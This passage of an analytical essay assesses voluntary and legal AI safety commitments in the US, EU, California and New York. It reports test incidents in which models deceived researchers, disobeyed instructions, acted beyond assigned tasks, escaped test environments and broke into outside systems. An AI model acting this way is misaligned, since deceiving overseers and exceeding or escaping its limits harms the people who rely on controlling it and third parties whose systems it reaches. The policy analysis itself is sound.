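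Amazon stores data for banks and governments, so it very probably watches for disloyal employees, but it scored zero because it had not said that it does this for Nova. Anthropic passed because of a passage in its policy, and nobody inspected the programme. The 17% therefore measures how much companies disclose about the security of their weights, and they may have good reasons to disclose little. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that at least one company met each indicator, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves.

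A company's silence is more informative for other promises. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. A company has good reason to advertise such a reward, since people can't respond to an offer they haven't heard of. A company that has published nothing about a reward therefore probably doesn't offer one.

Some scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92% on labelling images and audio, partly because those without image or audio models passed automatically. The eight with such models averaged 84%. Meta received a passing score for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did things that worked against the same goal.

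### Would the companies have acted anyway?

Wang and colleagues did not score companies that hadn't signed or measure what the signers did before 2023, so we can't tell from their scores what the commitments changed. Some of the practices began before the commitments. Many of the companies that label images use a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft and others founded in 2021, two years before the White House commitments. All 16 companies report what their models can do, but doing so also helps them sell the models.

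The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The type of company seems to explain this gap better than the date of signing. Six of the seven early signers also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%, though this is weak evidence because it had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in early 2024. Some commitments also made little sense for companies that mostly don't develop models and so have few weights to protect.

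### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), and four more joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company promised to publish a safety framework setting out which risks it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those limits. The companies had to release details of their limits before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

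*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks which developers have published a framework. The table combines this list with publication dates.

| Framework published | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Early February 2025, around the deadline | Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft |
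| By March 2025 at the latest | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia |
| Draft in February 2025, final version in August | xAI |
| Only a partial text by December 2025 | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Twelve of the 20 companies published a framework, although xAI's final version came six months late. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung covered only AI that runs on its devices.

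The dates when companies published their frameworks are some of the best evidence that a non-binding text has affected AI developers. In August 2024 METR analysed the frameworks of three companies, and by March 2025 it counted twelve companies with frameworks (METR, 2025). Four large companies published theirs within days of a summit whose date had nothing to do with their products. They might have written frameworks eventually, but their promise to publish one very likely explains the timing. The promise changed little for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which already had frameworks.

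The Seoul commitments seem to have led companies to publish safety frameworks on schedule, but not necessarily good ones. The companies decided for themselves what to put in them. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve and found that a company that adopted every leading practice from the others would score only 54%, which is still three times the median. They also found that vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has done what it promised.

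### Grades in 2026

The most prominent scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded them in six areas, including safety frameworks. The overall score is an average on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The December scores come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

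| Company | Signed at Seoul? | Published a framework? | Grade for framework | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | No | D− | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | 0.98 | 0.87 |
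| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | Not graded | 0.33 |

Four of these companies have no framework. Z.ai and Mistral had signed a commitment to publish one, and Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not. The experts gave one company in each pair a D− and the other an F, so the companies that signed and didn't follow through scored no better than those that never signed. Four companies are too few to prove much, but a signature alone is evidently a poor guide to what a company has done.

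Only Meta's overall score rose between the two editions. But the institute had added two indicators, on serious incidents and on military use, and one new expert had joined the panel. Small changes such as Anthropic's or OpenAI's may therefore have nothing to do with conduct. The drops at xAI and DeepSeek are much larger, although xAI also declined, for the first time, to answer the institute's questionnaire.

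The index shares many of the White House study's limits. The experts relied mostly on public documents, and the institute had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Two of the indicators are odd choices for a neutral grader. One is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and the other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The grades for frameworks are also not fully independent of those by Stelling and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, which developed the institute's indicators in this area.

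Even so, the index reveals problems that the White House indicators miss. OpenAI had passed all three indicators on red-teaming, which concern models about to be released to the public. It later told the institute that outside testers had finished their work only after many of its own staff had been using the model for some time. Because the promise was written with customers in mind, OpenAI can keep it and still leave models largely untested during this earlier internal use.

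### Weaker promises to pause

A framework matters most when a model turns out to be too dangerous and the company has to stop. The Future of Life Institute reported that the four highest-scoring companies had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own in that situation. The table shows what the institute's experts criticised in each published framework.

| Company | Framework | Criticism |
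|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.0 replaced a promise to pause with one to consider pausing, depending on competitors |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Requirements may change with competitors' behaviour, and management can overrule the safety advisory group |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Earlier promises to pause no longer have any effect |
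| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Weaker promises to pause, and the board has no power over releases |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | No procedure connects dangerous test results with decisions about release |

These policies change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from the first in September 2023 to the current version 3.4, five of them since February 2026. An outsider who wants to hold Anthropic to its promises must first check which version applied at the time.

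One of the experts thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks everywhere. That doesn't quite fit the timeline, since OpenAI had added its clause about competitors in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0. The companies may all have been responding to the same prisoner's dilemma, in which a conditional promise is reasonable. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they would support a pause if well-resourced developers in several countries stopped together on terms everyone could verify.

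At Seoul, AI developers promised not to develop or deploy a model above the limits, and as Freshfields summarises it, this promise did not depend on what competitors did. A company can still comply on paper, because it sets its own limits and can raise them. This is a serious design flaw, and independent drafters could have avoided it by setting the limits themselves, though perhaps fewer companies would have signed.

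Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. That is fair for the promises to pause but less true of publication, since all five companies with frameworks in the index have updated them, some in more detail than before. They did so as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, so the voluntary promise may not be what led to the updates.

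### Late and missing reports

The White House commitments also included a promise to publish reports on important new models, which usually take the form of model cards. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, in what it called an experimental release, and published the model card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate report, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. xAI had not signed the White House commitments, but it had promised at Seoul to be open about how it carried out its safety commitments.

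These cases are hard to call broken promises. The passages on reporting that Wang and colleagues used as indicators don't set a deadline, so Google could report late without violating them. The commitments also covered only models more powerful than the best ones available, which gave OpenAI an argument for not reporting on GPT-4.1. But a report published weeks after release is of little use to someone who has to decide whether to rely on the model. The drafters could have prevented this by requiring the report by the day of release.

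### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest case on the other side came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that, in internal tests, the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and done things beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, and it was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

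OpenAI made this costly decision even though competitors were still releasing models. It is evidence that companies sometimes put safety tests ahead of a launch, but much weaker evidence that a voluntary commitment caused them to. Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a limit on how often a model may deceive people. OpenAI applied its own standard, and its management could have overruled the safety advisory group.

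OpenAI also had commercial and political reasons to hold the model back. Businesses don't want a model that opens apps without permission, especially one meant to work unsupervised. The US government had also shown it was willing to step in. In June the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Holding the model back also did OpenAI limited harm, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before.

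Scorecards are badly suited to a case like this, because a company that tests a model, finds a problem and fixes it without telling anyone gets no credit. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI had planned a launch and confirmed that it was cancelled. Companies may have held back other models without disclosing it, just as military lawyers may have stopped cyber operations that the public never heard about.

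### Which promises companies keep

The White House indicators can be used to compare promises that differ in precision, cost and visibility. The table shows how many of the 16 companies passed each of seven indicators, as scored by Wang and colleagues. The other columns are rough judgments that are not from their study.

| Promise | Companies that passed | Precise? | Cost to the company | Easy for outsiders to see? |
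|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | 16 | Fairly | None; it helps sales | Yes |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 | Yes | Low | Yes |
| Say what a model should not be used for | 15 | Yes | Low | Yes |
| Red-team for every danger on a list | 2 | Yes | High | Partly |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 | No | Moderate | Partly |
| Run an insider threat programme | 1 | Fairly | Moderate | No |
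| Help citizens understand AI | 0 | No | Low | Yes |

How much a promise demands of a company seems to matter most. The three promises that nearly all the companies kept demand little or help the company, whereas three of the other four take substantial work or require a company to give something up. All 16 companies were scored as keeping the promise to join a forum, because they belonged to a consortium that the US government had set up. Only seven were scored as keeping the related promise that the forum should share information about risks.

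Precision alone did not get companies to act. The White House listed the dangers that red-teaming should cover, including biological weapons, cyber attacks and models that copy themselves, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all of them. Vague promises could be easier to meet, since almost any useful step counted as protecting children. But precision does make a failure easy to prove. Anyone can check that Mistral has not published a framework, while it would be hard to show that a company has failed to advance privacy.

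Visibility is harder to judge, because a study of public documents will nearly always give better scores for things that companies do in public. If every company secretly ran an excellent insider threat programme, the score for that promise would still be low. The promise to help citizens understand AI is an exception, because companies could have kept it cheaply and in public, but none passed. Perhaps they didn't know what would count as keeping it.

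The Seoul commitments allow a better comparison because the same companies made an easy promise and a hard one in the same text. Most signers published a framework, which was easy to do and to check, and had a deadline. A company that stops work on a dangerous model could lose its lead, and the four highest-scoring companies in the 2026 index have all weakened their promises to stop. This fits the theory that a text without penalties works better for rules a company can follow without losing much if its competitors don't. It also fits the chemical industry's code, which seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution.

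Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments that suit each company's business, and public reports on what companies have done, for instance six months after signing. The White House adopted some of these recommendations in a later set of commitments on AI-made sexual images, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms. Public reports would be more useful if companies also had to say what they were doing before they signed and which planned releases they had delayed or cancelled. Researchers could then begin to separate what a promise changed from what a company would have done anyway.

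## AI codes tied to law in Europe and the United States

The White House and Seoul commitments were not backed by law. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it explains how companies can meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that neglect those duties. The Code is the closest existing thing to an expert manual for frontier AI developers, because independent specialists wrote it for companies. California and New York instead require developers to publish their own safety frameworks and penalise those that break them.

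### Who wrote the European Code

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, deals with general-purpose models in a few short articles. Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, have to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The EU left such details to a code of practice.

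Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The title page of the safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) names nine of them, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake. Like the Tallinn experts, they did not speak for any government, but the Commission had appointed them and had to approve their text.

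The European Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have since confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Companies that sign and follow the Code have less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance in other ways.

Suppose the Commission asks two companies, only one of which signed the Code, whether they have properly assessed the risk that their models will help with cyber attacks. The signatory can show that it took the steps in the Code, while the other company must first persuade officials that its own method is good enough. In August 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.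 The Act requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

### What the safety and security chapter requires

The chapter contains ten commitments. A signatory that develops a new model with systemic risk has to do roughly the following:

1. Write a safety framework that states how much risk the company will accept, and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
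2. Look for possible risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber attacks, and harmful manipulation.
3. Test the model, normally with independent outside evaluators as well as the company's own staff.
4. Compare the results with the limits in the framework. If the risk is too high, add safeguards, or delay, restrict or withdraw the model.
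5. Protect the model's weights from outsiders and from disloyal employees.
6. Send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release.
7. Monitor the model afterwards and report serious incidents. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

These steps are much more specific than the Seoul commitments, and the reporting deadlines prevent the kind of delay that the White House commitments allowed. However, step 4 still lets each company set its own limits, which was the main flaw of the Seoul text. Officials can now ask the company to justify those limits.

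Signatories to the Code give their frameworks to the AI Office and must publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Mistral signed but had not published a framework by December 2025. It may have written one that only officials have seen, so a scorecard based on public documents could underrate the company.

### Who signed, and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are small, and the safety chapter probably does not apply to them.

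Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code* quotes a company statement saying that xAI supports AI safety but considers other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules an over-reach. xAI must therefore show in some other way that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

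Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, Meta called the Code too restrictive and said it set Europe "down the wrong path". Meta also complained that the Code went beyond what the Act requires. No Chinese developer has signed the Code.

Meta had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments, which nobody could enforce, but it refused to sign the code, which a regulator would use to judge its compliance. Its objections concerned more than safety, but it could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did. Meta still had to comply with the Act, so by refusing it gave up legal certainty to avoid these particular rules.

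The companies that signed were also the most likely to behave well without the Code. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had safety frameworks before the drafting began, and much of the chapter describes things they already said they did. A comparison of signatories with other companies would have the same self-selection problem as the research on the chemical industry. Political pressure may also have influenced companies' decisions about signing. Bertuzzi reported that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

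### Did companies weaken the text?

Developers had better access to the drafters than most other participants. Nearly 1,000 participants took part in the drafting, but the Commission also invited developers to separate workshops with the chairs. One way to check whether developers weakened the text is to follow the duty on outside testing from the first draft to the last. Developers have reason to resist this duty because it can delay a launch and lets outsiders examine an unreleased model.

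Under the first draft of the EU code, from November 2024, signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of models with systemic risk. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes the passage, which lists the AI Office and outside evaluators as examples of testers.

The final version narrows the duty with two exceptions, which Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises. A company does not need outside evaluators if the model is already proven to be comparably safe, or if the company cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. But the final version also requires evaluators to have relevant expertise and companies to give them adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning and a version with as few safeguards as possible. The first draft would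 have allowed a company to comply by giving a friendly consultant a week with the finished product.

Both lobbying and practical problems could explain the exceptions. Few organisations can test whether a model helps to make biological weapons, and a small update may not need another full review if outsiders have already examined the model. The exception for comparably safe models is more worrying, because the company is the first to judge whether its model qualifies and has a commercial interest in the answer.

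The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also gave up measurable performance indicators. It says that the drafters sharpened the reporting commitments instead and that readers should not expect indicators in the final text. Indicators would have made it easier to prove that a company had fallen short, so dropping them looks more like a real loss. To find out whether companies caused the change, a researcher would have to compare the revised wording with what developers asked for in their comments and workshops.

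### What signatories have changed

The Code has clearly influenced what people write. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model text for a hypothetical developer, draws primarily on the Code's safety chapter and secondarily on existing company policies and California's law. Any company that copies it will therefore adopt much of the Code's structure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter might shape expectations of frontier developers outside Europe as well.

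Google's framework contains more specific evidence of the Code's influence. In September 2025, two months after the Code appeared, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tests for. The Code uses the same phrase for one of its four compulsory risks. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework that April, so developers did not all agree that the subject belonged there. Google presented the addition as a result of its own research, and the Code was probably not the only reason, but the timing and wording suggest that the Code contributed to the decision.

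Signing the Code evidently did not ensure that OpenAI reported every incident. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a report the Act required after models escaped a test in May 2026 and interacted with RubyGems, a software package service. OpenAI did notify the EU about the Hugging Face break-in that July, a year after it signed the Code.

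None of this shows whether signatories' models became safer. The model reports that might help answer that question go to the AI Office, and outsiders cannot compare them with what the companies did before signing.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models, and restrict, withdraw or recall them. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

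On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. His firm represents AI providers in Europe, and he describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. He says the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready and either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, even companies that refused to sign the Code will have to measure themselves against it.

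OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the summer's incidents, in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office found these insufficient. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that its requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

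Formal investigations may follow. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open them against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Enforcement has so far consisted of questions, but the Commission was able to insist on answers when it found the voluntary documents inadequate, which nobody could do under the White House commitments.

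The Commission's limited capacity is a more serious constraint. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They have to supervise companies that each employ thousands of people and release new models every few weeks.

### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

The investigations may fail because the incidents happened during tests. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of AI models before companies place them on the market or put them into service. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) explains that the Act's definitions support this reading. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market, and a "provider" is someone who places a model on the market. A company could therefore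 argue that a model it has never released is not yet legally a general-purpose model, and that the company is not yet its provider.

The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duties cover a model's "entire lifecycle", starting with its large pre-training run. This reading makes practical sense, since a company would struggle to assess a model's risks before release if its duty to do so began only on release. The reading also fits the Commission's view that OpenAI should have reported the incident in May. But the drafters could have meant that a company must finish its assessment by the day of release, without making every accident before then a violation.

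Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally, because the exemption ends when the company puts the system into service. An agent that writes a developer's own code every day might count as being in service, but a model in a cybersecurity test probably would not.

The exemption also excludes tests "in real-world conditions", according to *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*. The Act uses this phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory with human participants. It does not seem to cover a model that gets out and attacks a real company, since neither developer had planned for its model to get out.

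The Commission's case is weakest if the tested model never reached the market and strongest if it was a version of one already on sale, since the Commission does not consider a model new just because the same company trained it further. The companies could also object that the incidents happened before the Commission had the power to fine anyone, since it was already discussing both cases with them on 31 July.

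Legal experts disagree. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher in Brussels who spoke to Soares, described the Act as product legislation, which regulators normally apply to things that companies sell. The dispute matters for the Code because an expert text that relies on a law for enforcement can be enforced only where that law applies. If the Act does not cover testing, the Commission cannot fine a company for breaking a promise in its framework to contain models during tests.

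### From ethics guidelines to the AI Act

In *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, Burri argues that the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act absorbed ethical norms that had taken shape outside official law-making. He calls this process "norm diffusion". The norms become binding when countries put them into their own laws, and international law follows late, if at all. His examples begin with principles for robotics that British researchers wrote in 2010, followed by a 2015 initiative by the engineers' organisation IEEE and the Asilomar principles of 2017. Burri co-wrote the section on law in the IEEE text, so he took part in the process he describes.

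The code most directly linked to law is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019 by a group of 52 experts that the Commission had appointed. BIICL traces the Act's rules on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to these guidelines. The table compares the guidelines' seven requirements with the duties the Act imposes on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

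| Guidelines, 2019 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to oversee the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Rules on the quality of training data |
| Transparency | Instructions for users and automatic logs |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in the data |
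| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly left to voluntary codes |
| Accountability | Technical documentation and quality management |

The Commission wrote in its 2021 proposal that the minimum requirements derived from the guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. Legislators rarely name their source so plainly, so this is some of the best evidence that a non-binding expert text shaped a law. Similar headings alone could be a coincidence, since almost everyone who writes about AI ethics mentions transparency.

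The guidelines did not create the political will to legislate. Ursula von der Leyen promised a law on AI in 2019, months after they appeared, when she was seeking to lead the Commission. They did not prevent legislation either, even on points where the experts had softened their text. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, complained that it had dropped the "red lines" he had helped to draft, and called the result ethics washing. One of those red lines was against scoring citizens' behaviour, and the Act bans social scoring.

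This precedent applies less directly to frontier developers because the 2021 proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, particularly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and then asked experts to work out the details. Unlike the guidelines, which supplied the law's content beforehand, the resulting Code interprets a law that already exists.

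### California and New York

California's SB 53 also grew out of an expert text. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. He asked a group of academics for advice instead. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. State senator Scott Wiener, who had sponsored SB 1047, built these ideas into SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The report may have helped a law pass, but it also made it easier to settle for a weaker one. The weaker law was probably still a gain, since Newsom had already rejected the stricter version.

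SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They have to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. It is unclear whether the EU's Act applies at that stage. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework.

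This last rule makes a company's voluntary promises legally binding but doesn't specify what the company must promise. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to give outside testers four weeks with every model, but gives them only two. Another promises no outside testing and does none. Only the first has broken the law, although it did more testing. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore penalizes companies more for breaking their promises than for setting low standards, which gives their lawyers a reason to remove ambitious promises.

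In December 2025, Anthropic separated its legal commitments from its voluntary ones by publishing a compliance framework for SB 53 and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The company can therefore set more ambitious goals in the voluntary policy without risking a fine, but it can also legally weaken that policy.

New York's RAISE Act shows more clearly how a text can be weakened. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace much of it with wording close to California's. The changes removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines by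 90 percent.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials judge a company by | The Act, with the Code as one way to comply | Its own framework, and reporting duties | Its own framework, and reporting duties |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
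| Fines possible from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

For a developer with annual sales of $30 billion, the maximum European fine would be $900 million, or about 11 days of sales. California's maximum for one violation would be less than 20 minutes of sales. The California fine would not by itself persuade a company to delay a profitable model, though a public lawsuit by the attorney general might hurt the company more than the fine.

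The federal government wants to stop states from regulating AI in this way. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. BIICL's article warns of a "collision course" between the federal government and the states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so removing SB 53 would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. The order may still discourage other states, although Huxiu describes an Illinois act that goes further than California's by explicitly covering model development and requiring annual outside audits.

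An expert manual could come under California's disclosure rules without new legislation. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. If a manual became one of these, companies would have to explain how they had used it. However, they could decline to treat a manual written by outsiders as an industry consensus.

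### Who writes the standards?

Cofone objects that laws like these often leave companies to write the rules that officials later judge them by. His main example is the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline for publishing technical standards. Without those standards, a company that sells software for detecting benefit fraud has to decide for itself how many innocent people the software may flag. If someone sues, the court will probably look at the company's own documents because it has nothing else to consult. Cofone thinks this happens partly because few people understand both the law and the engineering, and partly because standards bodies lack money and their industry members prefer loose rules.

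Cofone proposes a test: a rule works only if a regulator can use it to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. SB 53 largely fails this test, since the attorney general compares a company's conduct with the framework the company wrote. Parts of the European Code pass. An official can check its five-day reporting deadline without asking the company what it means, and the duty to use outside evaluators also mostly passes. The Code's limits on acceptable risk fail because companies choose them.

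The best reply is that company standards can be a starting point if a public authority can reject them. Cofone concedes that what companies write may not survive a regulator's review. For such reviews, the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how companies must give the Commission access to their models and how it can appoint independent experts to examine them. Hennessy's *European standardization in flux* also finds that the EU has robust ways to intervene in technical standard-setting, though using them could damage the standards bodies' legitimacy. For frontier models, the EU also had outsiders write the first text.

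This reply depends on the AI Office using its powers, and 36 evaluators cannot examine every model closely. The Code is also a stopgap until European standards for general-purpose models exist. Companies that follow those standards will be legally presumed to comply with the Act, which is a stronger benefit than the Code offers, so developers will have good reason to send engineers to the committees that write them.

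In the United States, developers plan to set standards more directly. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American brokers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight.

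FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the industry, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. A body with similar powers over AI developers would constrain them much more than any voluntary commitment they have made so far. Without a federal agency supervising it, that body would be more like the chemical industry's trade association, which never expelled a member.

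## Whether the cyber and private security results carry over to AI developers

The European Code interprets a single law, and California mostly holds companies to frameworks they wrote themselves. International lawyers could write something broader. The full title of Koh and Walton's appeal to these lawyers begins "September 12th's Red Alert", as listed in Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence Archive*. Tang (2026) reports in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* that Amodei committed Anthropic on 12 September 2026 to keeping outside evaluators permanently on site, and that Altman quickly followed.

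Lawyers could respond to this appeal with a treaty, a manual or a short statement like those of Koh's Oxford Process. The third Oxford Statement, which Just Security published, came out of an October 2020 workshop of more than 70 lawyers, diplomats, industry representatives and computer scientists. It briefly listed protections for elections that states already owe each other, and did not try to cover every relevant principle. A statement on AI could appear just as quickly, but if it listed only states' duties, it would reach developers only through their governments.

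### Texts already under way

The Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy is preparing the West Point Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare. Michael Schmitt, who directed both Tallinn projects, and Sean Watts lead the work and expect it to continue into 2027. NUS CIL's *AI Manual Workshop*, a report on a meeting in Singapore in April 2026, describes a process inspired by Tallinn. Specialists contribute drafts, a "red team" critiques them, and the editors plan to consult governments. The aim is to clarify existing law rather than make new law.

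The manual is for commanders and military legal advisers, so it won't cover how a company should test a chatbot. It could still affect developers that sell to armed forces. Jonathan Kwik, one of the drafters, told the workshop that lawyers must now examine how a system was designed, trained and tested, as well as the moment of attack. A military that took this advice would have to ask its suppliers for records of those stages. Watts said the project would capture a range of reasonable legal views instead of promoting one, so the text will be as hard to copy into a contract as the Tallinn commentary.

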